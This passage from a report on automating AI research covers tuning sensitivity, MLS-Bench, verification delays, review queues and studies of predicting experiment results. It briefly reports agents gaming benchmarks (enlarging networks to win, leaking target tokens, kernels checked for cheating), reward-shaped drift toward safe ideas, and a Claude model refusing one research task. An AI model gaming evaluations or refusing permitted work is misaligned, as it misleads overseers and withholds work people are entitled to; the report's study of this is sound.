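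An architecture can look bad in a small experiment simply because nobody found the settings it needs, since small models are much more sensitive to their settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries therefore have about a 28% chance of including a good setting for the smaller model and a 73% chance for the larger one.

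To show what thorough tuning can achieve, Lourie and colleagues revisited an old dispute about where to put the normalization steps in a Transformer's layers. These steps keep the numbers inside the network in a reasonable range. The original design put them after each block of calculation (post-norm), while nearly all later models put them before (pre-norm). The field took almost three years to settle the question. Lourie and colleagues trained about 1,500 models of 4, 34 and 134 million parameters, which together used about as much compute as five training runs of a billion-parameter model.

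Pre-norm did better than post-norm at every size tested and was easier to tune. At larger sizes, post-norm eventually overtakes it if each design has its own $\epsilon$, but pre-norm stays ahead if both share the same $\epsilon$. Small runs barely constrain $\epsilon$, because it matters most at sizes far beyond the data. Estimates of $\epsilon$ from separate samples of 128 runs per size varied widely.

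Lourie and colleagues chose pre-norm by weighing all this evidence, including how difficult post-norm was to tune. A program could run every experiment and fit every curve, but the curves alone couldn't have settled the question. It also helped that the right answer was already known. The method would be more convincing if it had picked the winner in an open dispute. Gundlach and colleagues also found almost the same scaling after undoing four later changes to the Transformer, including the position of the normalization steps, which doesn't fit easily with this result.

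### A benchmark for methods that generalize

*MLS-Bench*, released by Lyu, Yang and colleagues in May 2026, is meant to test whether AI agents can invent machine learning methods. Most other tests of agents on machine learning reward a better score on one fixed task, which an agent can achieve by tuning. *MLS-Bench* has 140 tasks in 12 areas. In each task, the agent may change only one component, such as an optimizer or a training objective, and has to beat at least three human methods whose code it can read.

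The agent's method has to work in at least three settings, which can be different datasets or model sizes. On each measurement, the worst human method scores 0 and the best scores 50. The task score is the geometric mean across settings, so failing in one setting lowers the score a lot. A method that scores 80, 80 and 10 gets 40, whereas an ordinary average would give it 57.

| | Average over 12 areas |
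|---|---|
| Best human method | 42.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.8 |

The human average is below 50 because different human methods win on different measurements. Opus 4.6 did beat the best human method in some areas, including robotics and optimization and theory, where it scored 50.1 against 41.3. Agents were allowed at most three test runs per task, far fewer than in an overnight loop. Newer models have since overtaken these, and Prime Intellect's contest suggests that they would do considerably better.

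More searching didn't reliably help. Lyu and colleagues let one system evolve a population of solutions and trained another model directly on its experimental results, while hiding one of the three settings from both. Scores held steady or rose on the visible settings but fell on the hidden one, a drop that an ordinary leaderboard would not have shown. Experts who read the agents' submissions found mostly recombined pieces of the human methods. New components were rare, and the agents usually gave no reason why they should work.

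Some agents beat the best human method on the benchmark simply by making the network bigger, so the evaluation also counts parameters and rejects any submission above a limit.

The benchmark by Lyu and colleagues provides limited evidence about scale, because large tests would make it too expensive. Its language model training tasks use models of only 345 million parameters. When the researchers shrank a task, they required the smaller version to rank the human methods in the published order. This is a sensible precaution, but a test that ranks familiar methods correctly may still rank a new one wrongly if its benefit depends on size, as the Transformer's did.

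In another experiment, five agents chose how to use a fixed amount of compute on models of 51 to 345 million parameters. Four of the five ended up with worse methods, so deciding which experiments to run was itself difficult.

### Rating on the six criteria

| Criterion | Settings | Architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed standard of success | Strong: lower loss on the same validation data | Strong at one size, weaker across sizes because designs can change places |
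| Verification latency | Minutes to hours in a small model | The same in a small model, far longer at full size |
| Cost per check | Low per run, but small gains need dozens of runs | High, because each design needs its own tuning at several sizes |
| Noise | High compared with typical gains | High, and extrapolation magnifies it |
| Fidelity | Good at the tested size, fair beyond it where a rule such as the one for learning rates holds | Fair for changes with a steady benefit, poor for those whose benefit depends on size |
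| Resistance to gaming | Fairly good if agents can't touch the scoring code or seeds, poor against lucky picks from many trials | Weaker, because a bigger network or faster code can pass for a better design |

Both columns assume that the training data stay the same. Lourie and colleagues rely on earlier work showing that models with equal loss have about equal abilities if they were trained on the same data, and they warn that this no longer holds when the data change. For example, a model trained on more code may have a higher loss on web text and still be more useful. The K2-Horizon developers therefore used small runs to predict benchmark scores at full size, rather than choosing their data mix by its scores in the small runs. These predictions led them to include more web text.

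## How long does each step take to show whether it worked?

A researcher can compare two learning rates in minutes on a small model but may need a month to compare them at full size. This delay, called verification latency, varies even more across research as a whole.

*The FIL Hypothesis* (Rozanov, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) lists how long several kinds of work take to show whether they succeeded. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* gives times from the development of SmolLM3, an open language model with 3 billion parameters, including times for ablations (experiments that change one component to see what it contributes) and pretraining (the main training on a huge body of text). Companies rarely publish how long their largest training runs take, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* uses leaked data for its GPT-4 figure.

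| Step | Latency | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Compiling and unit tests | Seconds to 5 minutes | Estimate; the upper end is the time Rozanov and colleagues give for building and testing the core of an operating system |
| Kernel timing | 2 to 30 minutes, with compiling | Rozanov and colleagues |
| Small training run | 5 to 10 minutes | Karpathy's loop; one of the tasks in Ning and colleagues, on eight H100 chips |
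| Large ablation | About 1.5 days | Hugging Face, for a model with 1 billion parameters on eight H100 chips |
| Full pretraining run | 30 to 100 days | Hugging Face for SmolLM3 (30 days); Transformer for GPT-4 (90 to 100 days) |
| Effects seen after release | Hours to months | Estimate |
| Worth of a research direction | Years | Estimate |

How long an effect takes to appear after release depends on how rare it is. If a fault appears once in 100,000 conversations, about 300,000 conversations give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A service with 10,000 conversations a day takes a month to reach that number. A service with 10 million a day takes less than an hour, so most of the delay is the time until somebody recognizes the fault. The dispute over a Transformer's normalization steps took almost three years to settle, and whether a research direction is worthwhile is a much broader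 question.

A faster compiling method can remove most of the wait when checking kernels, so Rozanov and colleagues are too pessimistic about kernels when they treat the time a check takes as mainly a property of the problem. Their view fits pretraining better, because the model has to work through its training text. Epoch AI estimates that the training time of leading language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It expects runs to stop getting longer at roughly nine months, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods and still finish with a better model.

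### What delay costs

In 90 days, a loop with one minute of work and one minute of checking can run 64,800 times in sequence. A loop that takes a day can run 90 times, and one that takes six weeks can run about twice. A training run as long as GPT-4's might not finish in that time.

Most cycles don't lead to an improvement. In Karpathy's two-day run, which Fortune described, 20 of the agent's 700 experiments led to one. At that rate, 90 cycles would produce two or three improvements, and two cycles would probably produce none. This comparison somewhat overstates the effect of delay, since a researcher with only two attempts will choose them more carefully than an agent with 700.

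Delay is an even bigger problem when the checks also train the system. Rozanov and colleagues count about 5 million games in the training of AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, and about 5 million problems in the training of DeepSeek-R1. Each result took less than a second to check. If each check took an hour and they ran one after another, a thousand would take 42 days and a million would take 114 years.

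They hypothesize from this that long delays will fundamentally limit methods that learn only from data. The severity of the limit depends on how many checks a system needs, and a million may be far more than necessary. They cite a model that reached top results in competition mathematics with 817 training examples, but object that training went through each example 15 times, for more than 12,000 steps. The objection is weak, because rereading an example doesn't require another experiment.

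### What parallel runs recover

Laboratories rarely run their checks one at a time. If each check takes time $\tau$ and $k$ of them can run at once, the number that fit into a time budget $B$ is

$$M = \frac{kB}{\tau}$$

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^M$$

Suppose one idea in a thousand works and a check takes a day. In 90 days, a laboratory that runs one check at a time has a 9% chance of finding a working idea, and one that runs a hundred at a time is almost certain to find one. If each check takes six weeks, the second laboratory completes about 200 checks in that time, and its chance falls to 18%.

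These formulas assume the attempts are independent, so none builds on the result of another. If a discovery takes ten steps that each depend on the result of the one before, and each step takes six weeks to check, the checks will take 60 weeks however many machines the laboratory has.

Hugging Face's advice on ablations is to test each change alone, then combine the successful ones and test again. A laboratory can test ten changes at the same time, but it needs all ten results before it can test the combination. It could avoid the wait by testing every combination at once, but that takes 1,024 runs instead of 11. That approach also works only for changes somebody has already thought of, and researchers get many of their ideas from the previous round's results.

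### Waiting, computing and reviewing

Long runs usually use a lot of compute, but the wait also depends on how many chips run at once. SmolLM3's main run took 30 days on 384 chips, or 276,480 chip-hours. With twice as many chips, it would have taken 15 days and the same number of chip-hours if the chips lost no extra time communicating. In practice they lose some, so shortening the wait takes more chip-hours.

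Experiments can also be quick and still use a lot of compute in total. One of Hugging Face's 1.5-day ablations takes about 300 chip-hours, roughly a thousandth of the main run. But the team ran more than 100 ablations, some much larger, and together with debugging they used 161,280 chip-hours, 58% as much as the main run. Epoch AI describes the same pattern at leading companies, where the final run follows experiments at various scales and models that the company never releases.

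A delay in one project doesn't have to leave chips idle. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in August 2026, new security rules restricted work on the company's Astra model, and its researchers had to wait. Within a week, the computing power used for one kind of training on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but work on other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power.

| What is scarce | What helps | What doesn't help |
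|---|---|---|
| Waiting time | Shorter runs, smaller models, more chips per run | More experiments side by side, if each needs the last one's result |
| Compute | Fewer or smaller runs, faster kernels | More chips per run |
| Human reviewing time | Automatic checks that filter the results, more reviewers | Faster chips or faster agents |

### Human review as a queue

Results that need a person's judgment wait in a queue. Suppose $\lambda$ results arrive each day and a reviewer can handle $\mu$. If arrivals and review times vary at random, the average time from a result's arrival to the verdict, in working days, is

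$$W = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}$$

If a reviewer can handle eight results a day and four arrive, each verdict takes a quarter of a day on average. If seven arrive, the average rises to a full day, even though the reviewer works just as fast. If ten arrive, delays keep growing because the backlog increases by two results a day, reaching 180 after 90 working days.

Faster agents make this queue longer. An automatic check can shorten it a lot, even if it catches only some of the bad results. If a program correctly discards four of the ten results, the reviewer receives six, and the average wait is half a day. But the program may also discard good results, which nobody will then see.

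OpenAI reports that by mid-August 2026 its research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. If each agent-workday took half an hour to review, a researcher would spend about an hour and a half a day reviewing. If each took two and a half hours, reviewing would fill nearly the whole day. The 3.1 figure measures how long agents ran, which is only a rough guide to how much they produced for people to read.

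People also delay agents in the middle of a task. Over six months at OpenAI, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An agent that needs an answer at midnight may wait until morning, even if the answer takes a minute to write.

Liang cites data from software companies that is consistent with this. The analytics company Faros AI tracked more than 10,000 developers and found that they wrote more code with AI, but their companies delivered software no faster. In a Google survey, each 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5% less software delivered. Neither source singles out review as the cause, and both cover tools from 2024 and 2025.

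### Giving up fidelity for speed

A team can get an answer sooner by accepting a less reliable one. One way is early stopping, which means ending a run before it finishes because it already looks worse than the others. Suppose a team has 16 training recipes and a full run takes 32 hours. It trains all 16 for 2 hours, continues the best eight to hour 4, the best four to hour 8, the best two to hour 16, and the best one to the end. This takes 96 machine-hours instead of the 512 needed to finish all 16 runs.

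On one machine, early stopping shortens the wait in the same proportion. With 16 machines, the winning recipe still takes 32 hours to run, so early stopping saves compute but no time unless the team trusts an earlier ranking. It also puts recipes at a disadvantage if they start slowly or, like some optimizers, overtake their rivals only near the end.

Small runs save time and compute. Hugging Face's 1.5-day ablation finishes 20 times sooner than a 30-day run, so 90 days allow 60 cycles instead of three. However, a small run's result may not hold at full size. To reduce that uncertainty, the team also ran ablations on the full 3-billion-parameter model, but with less than 1% as much text as the final run.

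Hugging Face considers a small run enough to reject a change that hurts, but wants longer training before it trusts a change that helps. This saves a lot of computing, but would discard techniques that work only in large models, which one of the researchers Forethought interviewed warned about.

The team also shortened the scoring by using only 1,000 questions from most benchmarks, including MMLU, a knowledge test with about 14,000. For a model that gets half the answers right, the smaller sample raises the standard error from about 0.4 to 1.6 percentage points. Models early in training are bad at choosing between options labeled A to D, so the team measured the probability the model assigned to the text of each answer. This reveals differences between models sooner, but the score is a weaker measure of whether a model can answer a question in normal use.

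Splitting a check into stages can make each attempt more useful. Rozanov and colleagues told models whether to fix compiling errors, crashes, wrong outputs or slow code next, depending on how far their last kernel had got. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the share of correct kernels rose from 21% to 33%. For most models, the share of kernels that beat PyTorch hardly changed. The advice barely helped models with extra training in code. The experiment is also weak evidence for the hypothesis about delay, because the checks took equally long with and without the advice.

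### From a faster step to a faster project

Suppose 80% of a project's time goes to work that becomes ten times faster, and the rest stays as it was. With $f$ for the share of the work that speeds up and $s$ for its speedup, Amdahl's law gives the speedup of the whole project:

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s} = \frac{1}{0.2 + 0.08} \approx 3.6$$

If a fifth of a project's work gets no faster, the whole project can become at most five times faster, even if the rest takes no time. If the rest becomes ten times faster, the unchanged fifth takes up 71% of the new total time. OpenAI likewise expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take a growing share of its researchers' effort.

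The result depends heavily on $f$, and researchers disagree about its value. Owen asked participants how much it would help if AI could run well-defined experiments, such as replacing one kind of attention with another and measuring the effect. One answered that this would automate 60% of their time, and another said it would save "hours or days in a multi-month project". A project would go 2.5 times faster if 60% of the work were removed, but only 2% faster if two days out of 90 were.

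Liang applies the law to Dario Amodei's forecast that AI could compress a century of biology into five to ten years. Liang argues that if 90% of scientific labor is routine, a tenfold speedup of the routine part is plausible and the law allows about tenfold progress overall. But tenfold progress is the limit, reached only if routine work takes no time. If routine work is ten times faster, overall progress is only 5.3 times faster, and the century of biology would take 19 years.

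The law holds only if the steps happen one after another. A researcher who writes the next experiment while the current one runs gains nothing from writing faster if the run already takes longer than the writing. The part that isn't sped up must also take as long as before. If faster coding produces so many results that reviewing and planning grow from 20% to 30% of the original total time, the speedup drops from 3.6 to 2.6.

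A laboratory may also prefer to do more work instead of finishing sooner. Gustafson's law describes this case. If the team still spends 20% of its time on judgment and is ten times as productive in the other 80%, it does 8.2 times as much work as before. Whether that work is also 8.2 times as useful depends on how much the extra experiments add when the team spends no extra time thinking about them.

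### The novelty bottleneck

Amdahl's law needs the slow share as an input. Liang's model from March 2026 is an attempt to explain where that share comes from. It treats a task as $E$ decisions, of which a fraction $\nu$ are novel, meaning that the agent can't predict what the person wants. Human effort is

$$H = (\nu + c_v + c_c + c_d)\,E$$

Here $\nu$ also stands for the effort of specifying the novel decisions, and $c_v$, $c_c$ and $c_d$ stand for the effort per decision of verifying output, correcting errors and dividing the task into pieces.

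If a program can check the output, people spend less effort on verifying and correcting. For $v$ between 0 (no automatic check) and 1 (a complete one), Liang uses

$$\frac{H}{E} = \nu(1 - 0.8v) + 0.05(1 - v) + 0.02$$

With $\nu = 0.3$, a complete check lowers human effort from 0.37 to 0.08 units per decision. A task with ten times as many decisions still takes ten times the effort. The constants are assumptions, and the 0.8 is hard to reconcile with Liang's own argument that a check reduces the work of verifying and correcting but not of specifying what one wants.

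In the model, errors also accumulate. An agent that gets each decision right 99% of the time completes 100 decisions without a mistake only 37% of the time. To keep the chance of no mistakes between inspections above 80%, a person has to inspect the work every 22 decisions. If an automatic check let the agent repair 80% of its mistakes, that interval would grow to 111 decisions. The number of inspections would fall to a fifth but would still grow in proportion to the length of the task.

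Liang acknowledges that this proportionality is built into the model. Every term is a fixed amount per decision, so the simulations were almost bound to produce it. Whether it holds in practice depends on whether the model's premises are true.

Karpathy's overnight loop is an exception to the premise that verifying means inspecting a fixed share of the output. A person writes the instructions once and a program scores each run, whether there are 100 or 700. Liang grants that human effort stays constant in cases of pure optimization, such as hyperparameter search, but thinks these cases are rarer than people assume. The goal of building an app that earns a certain income, for example, is incomplete because an agent could propose one that is barely legal. Kernels fall in between, since people still inspect the fastest ones for cheating but not the thousands of failed attempts.

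The model also treats decisions as roughly independent, but in practice one instruction can settle many of them. If each decision leads to ten smaller ones and a person makes only those at the top two levels, that person makes 11 decisions whether the project has 10,000 small ones or 100,000. Liang replies that detailed choices still need human input at every level. That seems right for a new research question, but not for a familiar experiment that has already been run many times.

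Liang thinks the premise most likely to fail is that agents don't learn during a task. If they did learn, and the chance that a decision needs human input fell as $1/t$, where $t$ counts the decisions so far, 1,000 decisions would need about 7.5 human inputs and 10,000 only about 9.8. Agents already learn a little during a task, and several in Prime Intellect's contest learned about random seeds. But they learned about the experiment, not about what a person wanted from it, which is harder to learn.

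Most of Liang's evidence is about how productive people are with AI, which doesn't show how their effort grows with the size of a task. OpenAI's records are more relevant because they show that agents need more steering as tasks get more complex. But a count of the tasks that needed an intervention doesn't show whether human effort grows in proportion to task size or more slowly. Finding out would require recording how many minutes people spend on tasks of different sizes with the same agent.

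## Can an experiment be judged before it is run?

A laboratory can save a lot of time and computing by rejecting a bad experiment before running it. Whether a program can help depends on what is wrong with the experiment.

### What a program can check in a design

An experimental design specifies what to change, what to compare it with, how many runs to make and what to measure. A program can check several parts of it in minutes:

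- **The code runs.** The program tries one training step on a few examples.
- **There is a control**, meaning a set of runs that leaves out the change under test. The program can list every setting that differs between the two sets.
- **The experiment fits the budget.** The program times a few steps and multiplies.
- **The design has enough statistical power**, the chance of detecting a difference of a given size if it exists.

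A program can't tell from this whether the results will separate the explanations that matter to the researcher. They will do so only if the explanations predict different results. For two hypotheses $H_1$ and $H_2$ and a result $D$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(H_1|D)}{P(H_2|D)} = \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)} \times \frac{P(D|H_1)}{P(D|H_2)}$$

If both hypotheses make the result equally likely, the last fraction is 1, and the experiment hasn't helped the researcher choose between them.

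### A flawed design that passes every check

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a small language model learns to reason from worked solutions. The researcher plans to train some copies on math problems with worked solutions and others on the same problems with only the final answers. Accuracy varies between repeated runs with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 2 points, the researcher needs about $16 \times 1^2 / 2^2 = 4$ runs of each kind. Each run takes three hours, so the eight runs use 24 of the 40 hours available. The code runs, the test problems are new to the model, and only the training text differs between the two groups.

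The models trained on worked solutions score 5 points higher, which could be because they learned to reason or because they write longer answers. Longer answers give the models more computation before the final result, and that might help regardless of what the text contains. Both explanations predict the gain, so the experiment can't distinguish between them.

A third group could train on worked solutions of the same length that belong to other problems. Four more runs bring the total to 36 hours, still within the budget. Suppose the researcher gives this group an 80% chance of improving if length helps and a 10% chance if reasoning helps instead. If the group doesn't improve, the odds shift toward reasoning by a factor of 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. The shift is limited because mismatched solutions might make the model worse and cancel out the benefit of length.

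A program could do this calculation once somebody had written down both explanations and what each predicts. It couldn't detect from the original design that an explanation was missing. The design is also flawed only for this question, since a company that just wants a more accurate model can adopt the worked solutions after the first eight runs.

### Experts' ratings before and after the work

Experts can rate a proposal before the experiment is run, but those ratings may not hold afterward. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested this with ideas for new ways of prompting language models, 19 written by human researchers and 24 by an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Experts had already rated all the ideas in an earlier study.

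Si and colleagues randomly assigned each idea to one of 43 researchers, within topics the researcher had chosen. The researchers could change details such as the dataset but not the proposed method, and they spent an average of 103 hours on the work. Then 58 reviewers scored the resulting papers and code without knowing who had written the ideas.

| Score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
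|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

On every measure, the AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas before the projects were carried out and lower afterward. With only 43 projects, the final differences are not statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that the human ideas were better. The evidence that the AI ideas lost more is stronger, because their scores fell by 1.0 to 1.8 points more than the human ideas' scores, a significant difference on all four measures. Reviewers may judge finished papers more harshly than proposals, but that would lower both groups' scores.

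Reviewers of the proposals had often assumed that the method would work, while reviewers of the papers could see whether it did. The paper reviewers also noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements, which the proposal reviewers had almost entirely overlooked. Six AI ideas called for human raters, whom the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save money. Excluding those six ideas didn't change the result.

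These experts' ratings of ideas were a poor proxy for results, since scores before and after the work were only weakly related. Among AI ideas, proposals rated more exciting tended to become papers rated less exciting. Some of this is noise, because only one researcher carried out each idea and four or five reviewers scored the result. The ideas also covered only prompting, and the AI ideas came from a model that is now old.

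### Running every idea

*AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* points out that learning which ideas are good requires results, which are sparse and arrive long after the idea. If experiments are short enough, a laboratory can run them all instead of predicting which ideas are good.

*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tests research ideas by running them. A language model proposes ideas in plain language, and a coding model writes ten versions of the code change for each idea, revising those that don't fit the existing code. The system runs the first version that fits as soon as chips are free, then returns a score. One task was to improve the pretraining of a 124-million-parameter model from the nanoGPT contest, with 25 minutes per run. The other was to improve post-training, the stage after pretraining,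 for a small model learning math.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 coded its own ideas, 90% of them produced a valid score on the pretraining task and 84% did on the post-training task. When GPT-5 coded Sonnet's ideas, those shares fell to 78% and 42%. Many of the failures were therefore due to the coding model, not the idea.

Si and colleagues tried two ways of learning from the scores. In evolutionary search, the model sees earlier ideas with their results, then proposes some variants of the successful ones and some entirely new ideas. The model itself doesn't change. Ten rounds of 50 or 80 ideas gave these results:

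| Task | Starting recipe | Best idea from the search | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training, accuracy | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Pretraining, time to target loss | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

The human result for post-training came from the best student in a Stanford course, and a lead of 0.6 points over it means little. In pretraining, the search was still far behind the contest's record. But with GPT-5 proposing ideas, three rounds of search with feedback found a better recipe than the same number of ideas generated without it. Only Claude Opus 4.5 kept improving steadily over more rounds. Sonnet found its best post-training recipe, a simplified version of the standard algorithm with tuned settings, by the second round.

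The researchers also used the scores as rewards to train an open model, Qwen3-30B, by reinforcement learning. Its average reward on the post-training task rose from 0.253 to 0.343, but its best ideas got no better. On the pretraining task, it increasingly proposed two simple changes, swapping one normalization method for another and averaging saved versions of a model. These made up 51 of 128 ideas at the start and 119 of 128 at the end.

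The reward explains much of this. An idea whose code failed scored zero, and complicated ideas failed more often, so the model learned mainly to propose ideas that run. A safe idea that always runs and reaches 48% accuracy scores 0.48 on average, while a bold one that reaches 69% but fails half the time scores only about 0.35, even though a laboratory would much rather have the bold one.

Some early ideas also leaked the tokens the model was supposed to predict, until the researchers added a test in which the model predicts one token at a time. They did not test whether the winning ideas work in larger models. The method also needs a lot of hardware, since one round of reinforcement learning on the pretraining task used 1,024 chips at once.

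### Predicting which idea will win

For longer experiments, a laboratory could ask a model to predict the results and run only the most promising experiments. Most studies of this approach test whether a model can pick the better of two options, so guessing would be right half the time.

The studies differ in where the pairs come from. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) takes competing methods from published papers, and *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) takes them from benchmark leaderboards. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares programs that agents wrote for machine learning competitions. *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) compares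 alternatives that an agent developed from the same earlier solution.

| Study | Test pairs | Best predictor without running anything | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 1,585 | 77.0%, GPT-4.1 trained on past results | 51.9%, GPT-4.1 without that training |
| Wen and colleagues, harder subset | 45 | 64.4%, the same trained system | 48.9%, majority vote of five experts |
| Mule and colleagues | 869 | 77.1%, a small model trained on past results | 61.1%, GPT-5 |
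| Zheng and colleagues | 18,438 | 61.5%, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 50.8%, always choosing the more complex program |
| Foster and colleagues | 1,000 | 69.4%, three models combined | 50%, guessing |

Training on past results helps a lot, but the baseline scores need careful interpretation. Wen and colleagues asked about each pair in both orders and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. Guessing at random each time would score only 25% under that rule, so GPT-4.1 without that training may have been better at predicting results than its 51.9% suggests.

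They also tested their system on 33 unpublished ideas, which it could not have seen in training, and it got 63.6% right. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. Each idea was compared with an existing method, so even always predicting that the new idea loses might beat 50%.

Many of the pairs were also easier to judge than real decisions, because Mule and colleagues and Foster and colleagues left out close contests, while researchers often have to choose among several similar options. When Zheng and colleagues asked for the best of a longer list, accuracy fell from 61.3% to 31.1%, though guessing is also less accurate on a longer list. Reasoning before answering raised accuracy from 55.9% to 61.3% in Zheng and colleagues' study, but a version of Mule and colleagues' model that explained its choices was less accurate, at 71.4%, than the version that only named a winner.

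Predicting the size of an effect is harder than predicting its direction. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, gave five current models 269 ideas for small competition tasks. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted whether the score would improve or get worse for 82% of the ideas. Always answering "worse" would have been right for about 57%. Its predictions had an $R^2$ of 0.49 with the real changes, so the two shared about half of their variation. Under a simple statistical model, choosing the idea with the largest predicted improvement captures $\sqrt{0.49} = 70\%$ of the gain from the best idea. All five models underestimated large changes. Bansal and colleagues ran each idea only once, so some of the prediction error may be noise in the results.

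Results from earlier experiments improve a model's predictions more than extra reasoning does. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 2,653 results that had taken about 172,000 chip-hours to produce. They measured how well Claude Opus 5 ranked new experiments, on a scale where 0 means no relation to the true order and 1 means a perfect match. Giving the model earlier results from the same setup raised its average score from 0.51 to 0.77. In one setup, it scored 0.89 with earlier results and little reasoning, but at most 0.65 without them, however much it reasoned.

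With the same records, ridge regression, a standard statistical method, averaged about 0.60, better than the language model without records. But when the records came from other setups, ridge regression fell to 0.25, while the language model reached 0.73. For example, in one setup that already used the Muon optimizer, a similar statistical method predicted that a variant of Muon would help, because such changes had helped elsewhere. Even without records, the language model correctly predicted that it would hurt performance.

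Predictions were most accurate when Foster and colleagues let a model first run small pilot versions of the candidates, which raised accuracy to 78.5% with five minutes and 84.0% with four hours. They then had an agent use predictions to choose among 15 candidates at each step. With or without pilots, this agent took about 15 hours to match the score that an unguided agent reached in 24. The pilots slowed the guided agent down at first because they used some of its time.

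### Scoring a series of experiments

A single experiment can fail for reasons nobody could have known, so Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, score whole series of them. The person or model under test designs experiments and interprets the results, while the same coding agent does the programming for everyone. If the best human expert needs $C_h$ hours of computing to reach a given score and the model needs $C_m$, the model's multiplier is

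$$m = \frac{C_h}{C_m}$$

Each of the eight tasks had a limit of 40 chip-hours. Claude Opus 5.5 refused one task. On the other seven, its multiplier was 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), which means it needed less than half as much computing as the best expert. However, the problems were fixed in advance and deliberately easy to score.

The models still made a basic error in experimental design. The strongest human participants first measured how much results varied between repeated runs, then ignored gains smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with another random seed. A program could easily require repeated runs and reject gains smaller than the variation between them.

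In four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn also withheld the scoring rule, so models had to build their own measures of progress. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop isn't statistically significant with so few tasks, but it is what one would expect if clear scoring had contributed to the higher multiplier.

### Anthropic's next-step test

Most research decisions, such as what to try next when a training run crashes, are smaller than a full experimental design. Anthropic tested various Claude models on these decisions using its researchers' sessions with Claude from January to March 2026. It found 129 moments when a researcher took a detour before getting back on track. Each model received only the work up to that point and suggested a next step. Another Claude, which had access to how the session ended, judged whether the suggestion was better than what the researcher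 did.

Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons. Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. Anthropic calls this an early signal of improving judgment but says it isn't a like-for-like comparison with people, because the human's choice had room for improvement in every case.

Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step was already strong, and the models won only about 20% of the time. Suppose that figure holds for Mythos Preview, and that a share $q$ of all decisions are detours while the rest are strong moves. Its overall share of wins would be

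$$W = 0.64q + 0.20(1-q)$$

If one decision in ten is a detour, the model wins 24% of the time. It wins more than half only if detours make up over 68% of decisions. The 64% therefore depends heavily on which moments Anthropic selected, though these estimates are rough because real sessions also contain many moves that are neither detours nor especially strong.

Hindsight can also bias the judge. Suppose the evidence before a detour gives a 70% chance that bad data caused a crash and a 30% chance that memory ran out, and each takes an hour to check. Checking the data first is the better choice. If the cause turns out to be memory, a judge who knows the ending may prefer the model that suggested memory, although that was the worse choice given the earlier evidence. The judge also compared a path that had visibly gone wrong with model suggestions that nobody had carried out.

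The test on strong moments shows that the judge doesn't simply favor Claude's suggestions. It doesn't rule out hindsight bias, which would make the researcher look worse after a detour and better after a success. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative because both models faced the same moments. The rise is just over twice its standard error if we treat the two results as independent. This is reasonable evidence that the newer model makes better suggestions when a researcher is about to go wrong, but not that it makes better research decisions than people overall.

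### Rating on the six criteria

| Criterion | Formal requirements of a design | Whether the experiment is worth running |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed standard of success | Strong | Strong if the aim is a higher score, weak if it is an explanation |
| Verification latency | Seconds to minutes | Minutes for a prediction, up to months for the result |
| Cost per check | Low | Low for a prediction, up to 100 hours of expert work for the result |
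| Noise | Low, if the variation between runs is known | High for ratings and for single runs |
| Fidelity | Poor: a design can pass and still not answer the question | Poor for expert ratings, fair for predictions based on similar experiments |
| Resistance to gaming | Weak: a designer can add a control that rules nothing out | Weak: rewarding results can favor safe ideas over better ones |

A laboratory that runs only the experiments a model favors gets no results for the ones the model rejects. To estimate how many good ideas it is losing, the laboratory would have to run a random sample of the rejected experiments.

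## Can a machine check what a result means?

After an experiment has run, somebody still has to decide what its result shows. Suppose an AI agent adds a "memory module" to a small language model. It trains five models with the module and five without, and average accuracy on questions about long texts is 64.0% with the module and 61.0% without it. The agent concludes in its paper that the module helps the model keep track of facts from earlier in a text. But the module also increases the number of parameters by 20%, and the improvement might come from the model's larger size.

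The conclusion rests on several claims, and a program can check some of them much better than others.

| Layer | Claim in the example | Can a program check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Number | The code produced the 64.0% | Yes, if the agent kept logs |
| Reproduction | Running the code again gives about 64% | Yes, at the cost of another run |
| Statistics | Chance is unlikely to explain a 3-point gain | Yes, if the logs include every attempt |
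| Explanation | The gain comes from better memory | Only against rival explanations that somebody has named |
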